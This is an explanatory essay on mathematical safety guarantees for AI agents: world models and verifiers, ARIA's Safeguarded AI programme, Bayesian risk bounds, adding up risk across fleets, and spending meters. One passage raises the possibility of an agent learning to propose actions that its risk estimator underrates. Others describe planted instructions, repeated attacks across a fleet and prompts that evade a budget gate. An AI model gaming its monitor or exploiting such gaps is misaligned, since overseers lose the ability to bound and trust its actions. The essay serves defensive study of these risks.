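Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of the world model, the specification and the verifier. A world model might be a simulator that nobody can interpret, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Specifications range from a panel's intuitions to a complete account of what people might want. Ordinary testing and automated attacks are in the lower half of the verifier scale. Only a method that gives a definite limit after a finite amount of work counts as strong.

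### A battery on a power grid

Suppose an AI system controls a large battery that steadies the frequency of an island's power grid. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. If it strays too far from 50 hertz, equipment disconnects and the island may lose power.

The world model would contain the equations that link frequency to supply and demand, the battery's capacity and response time, and the probability that a generator fails. It would also have to cover the islanders' behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting it. For example, the model might allow demand to change by up to 3 per cent in any minute, without saying how likely each change is. The verifier would then have to establish safety for every pattern of demand within that range.

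The specification might require the frequency to have at most a 0.2 per cent chance of leaving the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz during a day.

The verifier can't follow every possible day separately. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, suggests using certificates that are hard to find but much easier to check. One kind gives every state of the grid a risk score, which is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the frequency is out of range. Suppose the verifier shows that from any safe state, the average score a minute later is at most one millionth higher. If the score starts at 0.0005, its average after the 1,440 minutes of a day is at most

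0.0005 + 1,440 × 0.000001 = 0.00194

Here the score stops changing once the frequency leaves the range. Every such failure counts as at least 1 in the average, so the probability of failure is at most 0.194 per cent, which meets the specification. An untrusted AI can search for the scoring rule, because a bad rule will fail the check.

The real grid may still behave differently from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is certain to be safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000 and each step lasts a minute, that lower bound is about 87 per cent for a day. The 13 per cent allowance for errors in the model is far larger than the 0.2 per cent that the verifier established.

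Ammann therefore describes systems that also have a monitor and a backup controller. If demand jumped by 5 per cent in a minute, the monitor would detect that the model no longer applied and hand control to the backup. The operator couldn't switch the system off instead, because the grid would still need balancing. The operator could also certify the controller for one day at a time, which makes the proof easier and gives errors less time to accumulate.

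### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA originally hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine British teams would work on quantitative guarantees for particular applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

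In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI models for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the abilities planned for the specialised models. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the competition to software tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that the original plan assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved wrong. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI rather than to control how companies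 deploy it.

By late 2026 ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code used by millions of Android devices. It was still recruiting, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for teams seeking £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The team on one of the earlier projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. ARIA's web page describes no AI system that already runs a physical process under the kind of guarantee ARIA first planned.

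Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start because software follows exact rules. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) describes the aim as a proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed this can work outside a laboratory. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. But the effort needed for a proof grew quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

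### The most pessimistic plausible theory

No expert could write one reliable world model for everything a general-purpose agent might do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes starting with many rival theories of the world and using data to update the probability of each. Before an agent acts, software checks what the more pessimistic of the plausible theories predict.

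Suppose an agent proposes an action, and four theories disagree about its risk:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.5% |
| C | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 2.9 per cent. An operator who uses this average and allows actions with up to a 5 per cent risk would approve the action, although the real risk is 20 per cent if C is true.

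The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 1.2 per cent, C stays, because 9 per cent is more than 1.2 per cent of 99. D drops out, because 1 per cent is less than 1.2 per cent of 100. Of the remaining theories, C predicts the highest risk, so the software uses C's 20 per cent as its risk estimate and blocks the action.

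The operator chooses a failure probability δ, and the theorem requires α to be less than δ times the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every proposed action is at most the highest risk predicted by any theory kept. If the four theories began equally likely and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.05 × 25 per cent, or 1.25 per cent, so 1.2 per cent is small enough.

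The proof works because data from the true theory are unlikely to make that theory look very improbable. Bengio and colleagues compare 1 divided by the true theory's probability to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to profit. In the example, the price starts at 4. The chance that it ever reaches 80, a twentyfold rise, is at most one in 20, since otherwise an investor could make money on average by buying at 4 and selling if the price reached 80. The true theory's probability therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of always staying above 1.25 per cent, which is high enough for the method to keep the theory.

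This single 5 per cent allowance covers the agent's whole future, whereas SafeCommit's applies separately to each decision. But the risk of the permitted actions themselves still adds up.

The method doesn't require independent data, but its other assumptions are hard to meet. The true theory, or one that makes the same predictions, must be on the list from the start. That theory must also describe harm correctly, and the software must calculate the probabilities accurately. A longer list is more likely to include the truth but makes the method more conservative. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below one in 20 million, and a single far-fetched theory could then block a harmless action.

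Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options. Each option has some of ten features, and the agent has to learn which features bring rewards. Each of the 1,024 possible answers is a theory. If a reward exceeds a certain level, an explosion ends the game, so the options with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns at each setting.

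When α was very small, the method blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. In between, it did about as well as using the average prediction, though at some settings the agent died more often and earned less than it did with the average. In this game, 95 per cent confidence would require α below about one in 20,000, so the guaranteed version would probably block nearly every action.

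The game was small enough for a computer to consider every theory. Bengio and colleagues list doing this at a realistic scale as an open problem, along with limiting excessive caution and turning a written description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent might also learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

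### People, biology and machines that don't match the proof

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have never obtained strong guarantees about a complicated machine's effects on the world. Engineers formally checked the software on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but the check covered errors in the program, not a broken transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50 per cent failure rate only to about 40 per cent.

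Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a new virus may take years to appear. Even with a perfect theory, the verifier would need measurements of the body it was predicting. Mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce 1.4 million petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly estimates that modeling the biology alone would require something like a thousand years of progress.

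Part of this dispute is about what Dalrymple and colleagues were proposing. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. A reader of Dickson's essay correctly replied that nobody needs to simulate a body to build one. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would keep the risk of harmful use below a set limit for any DNA sequence. Dickson's objection is strong against this second proposal, because the AI would have to judge sequences nobody has seen before.

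Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies. First, a model can include uncertainty. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out a dangerous plan would need a good understanding of the world, so good models must be possible. Third, every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

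The last reply gives a persuasive reason to write assumptions down, since a regulator can then challenge them. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker, because an agent needs only one working plan and can correct its mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to rule out harm in advance across everything that might happen. Including uncertainty in the model keeps a guarantee from being overstated but can make it useless. If the model allows a stranger to reply to an email in any way, almost any email could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to block it.

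A specification can also leave out a harm that everyone would recognise. If the specification mentioned only frequency and the battery controller also controlled the switches, it might keep the frequency in range by cutting power to a hospital. An engineer can add a rule about hospitals, but would need another for people who depend on medical equipment at home. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that simple measures of harm tend to fail once a capable system optimises against them. They reply that other approaches to AI safety also require people to define what they want, and that AI can help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

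Dickson's last objection is that the buyer of a certified machine can't easily tell whether it matches the one in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, which would help if manufacturers built it into their machines. Ammann still lists linking a proof to the system a person is using as an unsolved problem.

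Some proponents would avoid modelling the world by proving things about the AI's own workings instead. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes software that studied a neural network trained to add numbers, rewrote its method as a short program and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The talk calls this a toy example. Addition is an unusually easy case because everyone agrees on the right answer. The talk also argues that general AI without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, as selling drugs without them already is.

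The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, judged that such techniques can't yet give strong assurance about frontier AI systems. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity is consistent with that judgement.

### Stating the right theorem

One obstacle has shrunk greatly since 2024, because AI can now write formal proofs far longer than any person could. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude began in August contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic.

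Nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day by establishing four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and specialists had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
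3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, which two independent programs confirmed.
4. Several separate proof checkers accept the proof.

The checkers have also become more reliable. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that AI agents had found flaws in Lean's own checker. Lean now comes with several other checkers, one of which has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent.

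Checking the statement still takes human judgement. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). OpenAI had never said that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker would think the computer had confirmed more than it had.

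The same mistake could be dangerous in a safety proof. Mathematicians have had a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, but nobody has one for "this agent will not harm the company's customers". Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely. Dickson granted in 2024 that AI would help with proving theorems but doubted that it would help as much with modelling the world, and the proofs of 2026 do not resolve that doubt.

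### A guarantee without a world model

The top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models is to use no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Differential privacy comes close to this, because its proof uses only the query's sensitivity and the noise distribution, both of which the agency knows.

Differential privacy doesn't need a world model only because its guarantee doesn't cover most of what happens in the world, including the rise in Rick's insurance premium. Data-flow rules such as CaMeL's don't need one either, because they limit where data may go but not what people do with it.

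## Adding up risk over many actions, agents and months

A company whose agents run a million episodes a year needs a limit for the whole year, so it needs a rule for adding up the limits on single episodes. Two simple rules hold for harm in every case.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If an agent takes 40 actions and each has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of any harm in the episode is at most 0.4 per cent. This holds even if the actions influence each other, because any overlap between the events makes the true probability smaller than the sum. The average number of harmful actions in an episode is exactly the sum of the 40 probabilities, however the actions are related. Both rules need each action's probability of harm under the conditions in which the agent actually takes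 it, and a figure measured in isolation may be too low.

### Why harms don't cancel

Neither rule offers anything like the square-root saving of advanced composition. That saving exists because positive and negative privacy losses partly cancel.

No episode can lower the total count of harms. An episode in which nothing goes wrong adds zero, and it can't undo a leak from another. If each of a million episodes has a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the expected total is 1,000. If the episodes are also independent, the standard deviation is about 32. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and only the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number.

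The saving does survive when the limit is on how far an agent departs from a baseline. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, each action is between e^−0.1 and e^0.1 times as likely as under the baseline. The logarithm of that ratio can be positive or negative, so it behaves like a privacy loss. Over 100 steps, the probability of any given harm is at most about 320 times its baseline probability, plus an allowance δ of one in a million. Adding the per-step limits would permit a factor of 22,000. The limit has to apply in both directions, which rules out quantilizers. The allowance δ also adds up across episodes, as the probability of harm does, so one in a million per episode permits an average of one extra harmful episode a year in a fleet that runs a million episodes a year.

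### A million episodes a year

The table shows what different limits per episode mean for such a fleet. The last column uses the conformal formula, which can't certify a risk below 1/(n + 1) from n calibration episodes.

| Limit per episode | Expected harms a year | Chance of at least one, if episodes are independent | Harmless calibration episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 1,000 | Almost certain | 999 |
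| One in a million | 1 | 63% | About a million |
| One in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | About 100 million |

A thousand harmful episodes a year might be tolerable if each one is a misdirected newsletter. If the harm is a catastrophe, such as destroying the only copy of customers' medical records, the company might want at most a 1 per cent chance of one or more in a year. The union bound then requires a limit of one in 100 million per episode, or one in four billion per tool call if an episode has 40 of them. Collecting enough episodes to calibrate to that limit would take the whole fleet a century, and all of them would have to be harmless at the chosen threshold. Assuming that episodes are independent would lower the bound on the yearly risk only from 1 per cent to 0.995 per cent.

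Even after a year of a million actions without a catastrophe, the 3/n rule allows a rate of up to three in a million, or three catastrophes a year.

Different harms also need separate totals. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) compare the problem with bank capital, which both know from their work at the US Federal Reserve. A bank can hold one reserve against all its loans because every loss is in money, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss on any loan, and later income can make up the loss. An agent might expose a customer's record, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in the same episode, and no reserve can make the exposed record secret again. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between these harms, and that setting one only hides a value judgement inside a constant.

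### Copies of one model

Expected harms add in the same way whether or not agents fail together, so the expected total can hide a very uneven risk. Suppose a fleet runs a million episodes a year, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a faulty update makes every episode harmful. If nothing else goes wrong, the fleet averages 1,000 harms a year, but it causes a million in a year with a faulty update and none in any other year.

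Nagaraj and Lee prove that a larger fleet doesn't dilute this kind of risk. In their model, each agent's harm is the sum of a part that is independent of the other agents and a part that comes from a shock they all share. Suppose the independent part averages 1 unit a year, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault that adds 100 units to every agent. The expected harm is 2 units per agent. In the worst 5 per cent of years, though, the average is

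100 × 0.01/0.05 + 1 = 21 units per agent

and it stays close to 21 however many agents the company adds. Without the shared fault, the average for those worst years would approach the ordinary average as the fleet grew. These figures are only an illustration. Nagaraj and Lee name calibration to real deployments as the central open problem, and a company has little data on how often a shared fault occurs.

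Faults can also spread from agent to agent. In the same paper's model of contagion, the outcome depends on the average number of other agents that a compromised agent infects. If that number is below 1, outbreaks die out. If each agent exchanges messages with ten others and passes on the fault 15 per cent of the time, the number is 1.5, and a large outbreak reaches about 58 per cent of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups would cap an outbreak at about 6 per cent of the fleet, and running the agents on different AI models, so that the fault passes on only 9 per cent of the time, would prevent large outbreaks. The 6 per cent cap assumes that the fault starts in one group. An attacker who could start it in all ten could still infect about 58 per cent of the fleet.

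When agents copy one another, testing one alone gives the wrong rate of harm. If each agent adds half of its peers' average harm to its own, for example by escalating when they escalate, the fleet causes twice as much harm as the separate tests would suggest. The addition rule still holds, but the rates from those tests are the wrong numbers to add.

### Harm that no single agent causes

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes three agents that hold different tables. One matches customer numbers to names, one lists the products bought under each customer number, and one has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. They can then infer that he is probably worried about his heart, even though none of the agents disclosed anything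 sensitive.

The union bound is valid here, but it covers only the events on the operator's list. If the list contains "agent 1 leaks a secret", "agent 2 leaks a secret" and "agent 3 leaks a secret", all three probabilities can be zero even though the secret gets out. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this kind of disclosure "composition", which is also privacy theorists' term for the rule that is supposed to account for it.

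Patil and colleagues tested defences in 119 scenarios and gave the attacking model a correct plan of what to ask. When two of the defending models reasoned step by step before answering, they blocked only 31 to 39 per cent of the sensitive queries. Telling each agent to consider what the questioner might be trying to infer raised this to between 89 and 97 per cent, but the success rate on harmless requests fell to between 53 and 62 per cent. In a third version, the agents pooled their records of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer. They blocked 86 to 90 per cent of the sensitive queries and completed 66 to 70 per cent of the harmless requests. Pooling the records gave the better balance, probably because no single agent can otherwise see all the questions together.

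Some researchers have tried to derive the total leak from limits on each agent. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider a chain in which each agent has its own secret and passes its output to the next. If agent i's output reveals at most ε_i bits about that agent's secret, their theorem limits what the final output of N agents reveals about all the secrets to

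Σ 2^(N−i) × ε_i

For five agents at 0.1 bits each, this gives 3.1 bits instead of 0.5. The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent and that earlier secrets reach later agents only through the outputs.

Even this generous formula fails if agents share other information. Suppose the first agent scrambles a secret yes-or-no answer with a random key, and the second agent also has the key. The scrambled answer reveals nothing by itself, and the second agent reveals nothing about its own secret, so both limits are zero and the formula gives a total of zero. But the second agent can unscramble the answer and publish it. If the agents' other inputs are independent, each agent can pass on no more about earlier secrets than it received, so the plain sum is enough, without the doubling.

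Approving agents one at a time has a similar limit. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden goal alone, may reach it by combining their abilities. Franco and Gershenson prove that no list of approved agents can be exactly right about which pairs are safe. In a simple version, agents A and B each hold a different locked file, C holds the key to A's file, and D holds the key to B's. A is safe with D, and B is safe with C, so all four belong on the list. But A and C together can open A's file. An operator can keep a shorter list, such as only A and B, but this excludes some safe pairs, such as A and D. A monitor that read every agent's context would also help, but if the agents belong to different companies, those companies may not allow one.

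### When earlier actions change later risks

Some harms require an agent to pass several milestones, such as finding a server, getting a password, gaining administrator rights and switching off the backups. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the total risk depends heavily on what the agent keeps after a failure. Suppose there are k milestones, each attempt at one succeeds with a small probability p, and the agent has B attempts in all. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about

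B × p^k

If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is about

(B × p)^k / k!

With four milestones, p = one in 1,000 and 100 attempts, the first formula gives one in ten billion and the second gives about four in a million, about 40,000 times as much. An operator can therefore greatly reduce this risk by wiping an agent's notes, files and permissions after each failure.

The same test results support very different claims depending on whether failures erase the agent's progress. Suppose a tester starts an agent ten times at each of the four milestones and it fails every time. The tester can then say, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing within a given number of attempts. That number is 169 if failures erase its progress, but only ten if they don't.

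Both claims require that p be an upper limit after every possible history, not just on average. Suppose 1 per cent of episodes contain a planted instruction that makes every attempt succeed, and in all other episodes every attempt fails. A tester who starts fresh episodes at each of two milestones will measure a 1 per cent success rate at both. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both milestones, but the true chance is 1 per cent. Baheri and Wei's certificate for shields avoids this error by taking the worst permitted call in every state, provided the states record everything that affects the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that tests from prepared starting points can't show that the limit holds after every history.

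Past episodes matter even more when attackers learn from them. Suppose each new version of an attack has a one in 1,000 chance of working. An attacker tries versions until one succeeds, which takes about 1,000 episodes on average, and then repeats it. If the attacker can reach the whole fleet and nobody changes the system, almost all of the remaining 999,000 episodes that year cause harm. The measured rate was correct for new attacks, but most of these episodes repeat an attack that already worked. Nagaraj and Lee add that a shared model makes the search more worthwhile, since one successful attack may work on every copy.

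### Three recent attempts at a total

Operators want to check a total while agents are still working, so they need a limit that, like a privacy odometer's, holds whenever they choose to look. Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, offers a running limit for the cost of agents in tokens, money and carbon emissions. Software forecasts the cost of each action. If S_k is the amount by which the first k actions have together exceeded their forecasts, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

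S_k ≤ kμ + σ√(2k ln(1/δ)) for every k at once

where μ is the average forecasting error and σ measures the spread of the errors. The square root returns because a forecast can be too high as well as too low, so the errors partly cancel. With μ = 0, σ = 100 tokens and δ = 5 per cent, the limit after 100 actions is about 2,450 tokens.

That formula is slightly too optimistic, because a random walk eventually crosses any boundary set at a fixed multiple of √k. The exact version in the paper's appendix has an extra logarithmic factor, which raises the limit in this example to about 3,000 tokens at best. The theorem also assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Besanson reports that data from real chatbot conversations don't support this assumption and recommends a boundary based on the observed variance instead.

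The method would be hard to apply to harm. It limits how far the total exceeds a forecast, so a fleet forecast to cause 1,000 harms would still be expected to cause about 1,000. It also requires an accurate measure of each action's cost or harm soon afterwards. A token bill provides this for cost, but a leak may go unnoticed for months.

In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) study rare, severe failures in chains of agents. They look for a chain's value-at-risk, the loss it exceeds with probability at most α. Their algorithm divides α among the agents and applies the union bound. Suppose two agents fly a drone through two rooms and α is 5 per cent. If the first comes within 40 centimetres of an obstacle in 3 per cent of flights and the second in 2 per cent, the drone keeps at least that distance in both rooms in at least 95 per cent of flights. The algorithm tries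 different divisions of α and different chains of agents, and picks the best.

The union bound is valid even if the agents' failures are related, but Shabadi and Alur prove that the result is nearly the best possible only when the agents' losses are independent. They estimate the probabilities by sampling, so very small values of α again need huge samples. A chain's loss is the largest loss of any one agent, not the sum. That suits a drone, for which the closest approach matters most. It can mislead for data leaks, since ten agents that each expose one record have the same loss as one agent that exposes one record.

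Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that continually estimates the risk from an AI system's data, hardware and model, and intervenes when any of the three exceeds its risk budget. To keep all three within budget for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, they allow each component a failure probability of δ/(3T) at each step. For δ = 1 per cent and 1,000 steps, that is about three in a million. The method uses the union bound again, and the guarantee holds if the software's estimated probabilities are accurate.

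To set a limit on the whole system's risk, Banerjee and Raju also assume that the total is at most the sum of the three component risks plus an interaction error, and that this error has a known upper bound. A leak that arises only when several agents combine their data is an example of such an interaction. If the three budgets add up to 3 units and the interaction error could be as large as 10, the certified limit is 13. Banerjee and Raju accept that in complex systems someone may have to estimate the interaction error instead of assuming it is small, but their theorem doesn't include a way to do so.

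### A meter for what software can count

An operator can avoid many of these problems by limiting quantities that software can count before an action takes effect. A company might limit its agents to a combined daily total of £5,000 in payments to suppliers, 200 messages to outsiders, and 100 files moved to an archive that keeps them for a month.

Before each action, the meter would reserve the full amount from the shared total, or refuse the action if too little remained. Without this reservation, two agents could both see £1,000 left and both spend it. If a payment failed, the meter would release the money. Every agent must use the same meter, since giving 1,000 agents separate limits of the same size would permit 1,000 times as much spending.

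Daily spending limits add up by ordinary arithmetic. If the agents can together pay out at most £5,000 a day, they can pay out at most £35,000 in a week, even if every copy of the model fails at once, several agents conspire or an attacker finds an instruction that always works. If the company notices fraud within three days, it can lose at most £15,000. Calculating these bounds requires no calibration episodes and no assumption that failures are independent. But because the allowance renews automatically each day, total losses can still grow without limit, so the company also needs a yearly cap or someone who checks the payments.

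These limits are easier to enforce than a limit on the probability of harm because each payment request includes the amount. Software can add it to the total without judging whether the payment is a mistake. The probability of harm doesn't appear in any single request or episode, so somebody has to estimate it from many episodes in which people have already identified any harm.

The limit has to block actions rather than just discourage them. In simulations, Besanson compared a strict gate with a penalty that made an agent weigh each action's value against how much of the budget it would use. Even when the penalty was set so that average use matched the budget, the agent exceeded the budget in 91.5 per cent of runs. With the gate, the agent never exceeded the budget and could still use 99.9 per cent of it.

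However, attackers can get past a gate that relies on forecasts. When Besanson simulated attackers who knew how the gate worked, prompts that made a model write eight times as much as usual always got through, and they cost 3.8 times the upper limit the gate had calculated. A meter should therefore reserve the most an action could cost and have the outside service enforce that maximum. This leaves some of the budget unused while actions are in progress.

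Counting works only if the count reflects the possible damage. One email can contain an entire customer database, so a limit of 200 messages does little for privacy unless the meter also counts the records and recipients in each message. Even then, a single record may account for most of the harm. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection and repair can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible, if no review catches the action in time. The operator would set the agent's limit to zero for actions that could cause such harm and have a person carry them out.

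A meter also gives attackers a new target. Someone who can't make an agent steal money might still get it to send 200 pointless messages early in the day. That would use up the company's daily limit and stop all its agents from writing to customers until the next day.
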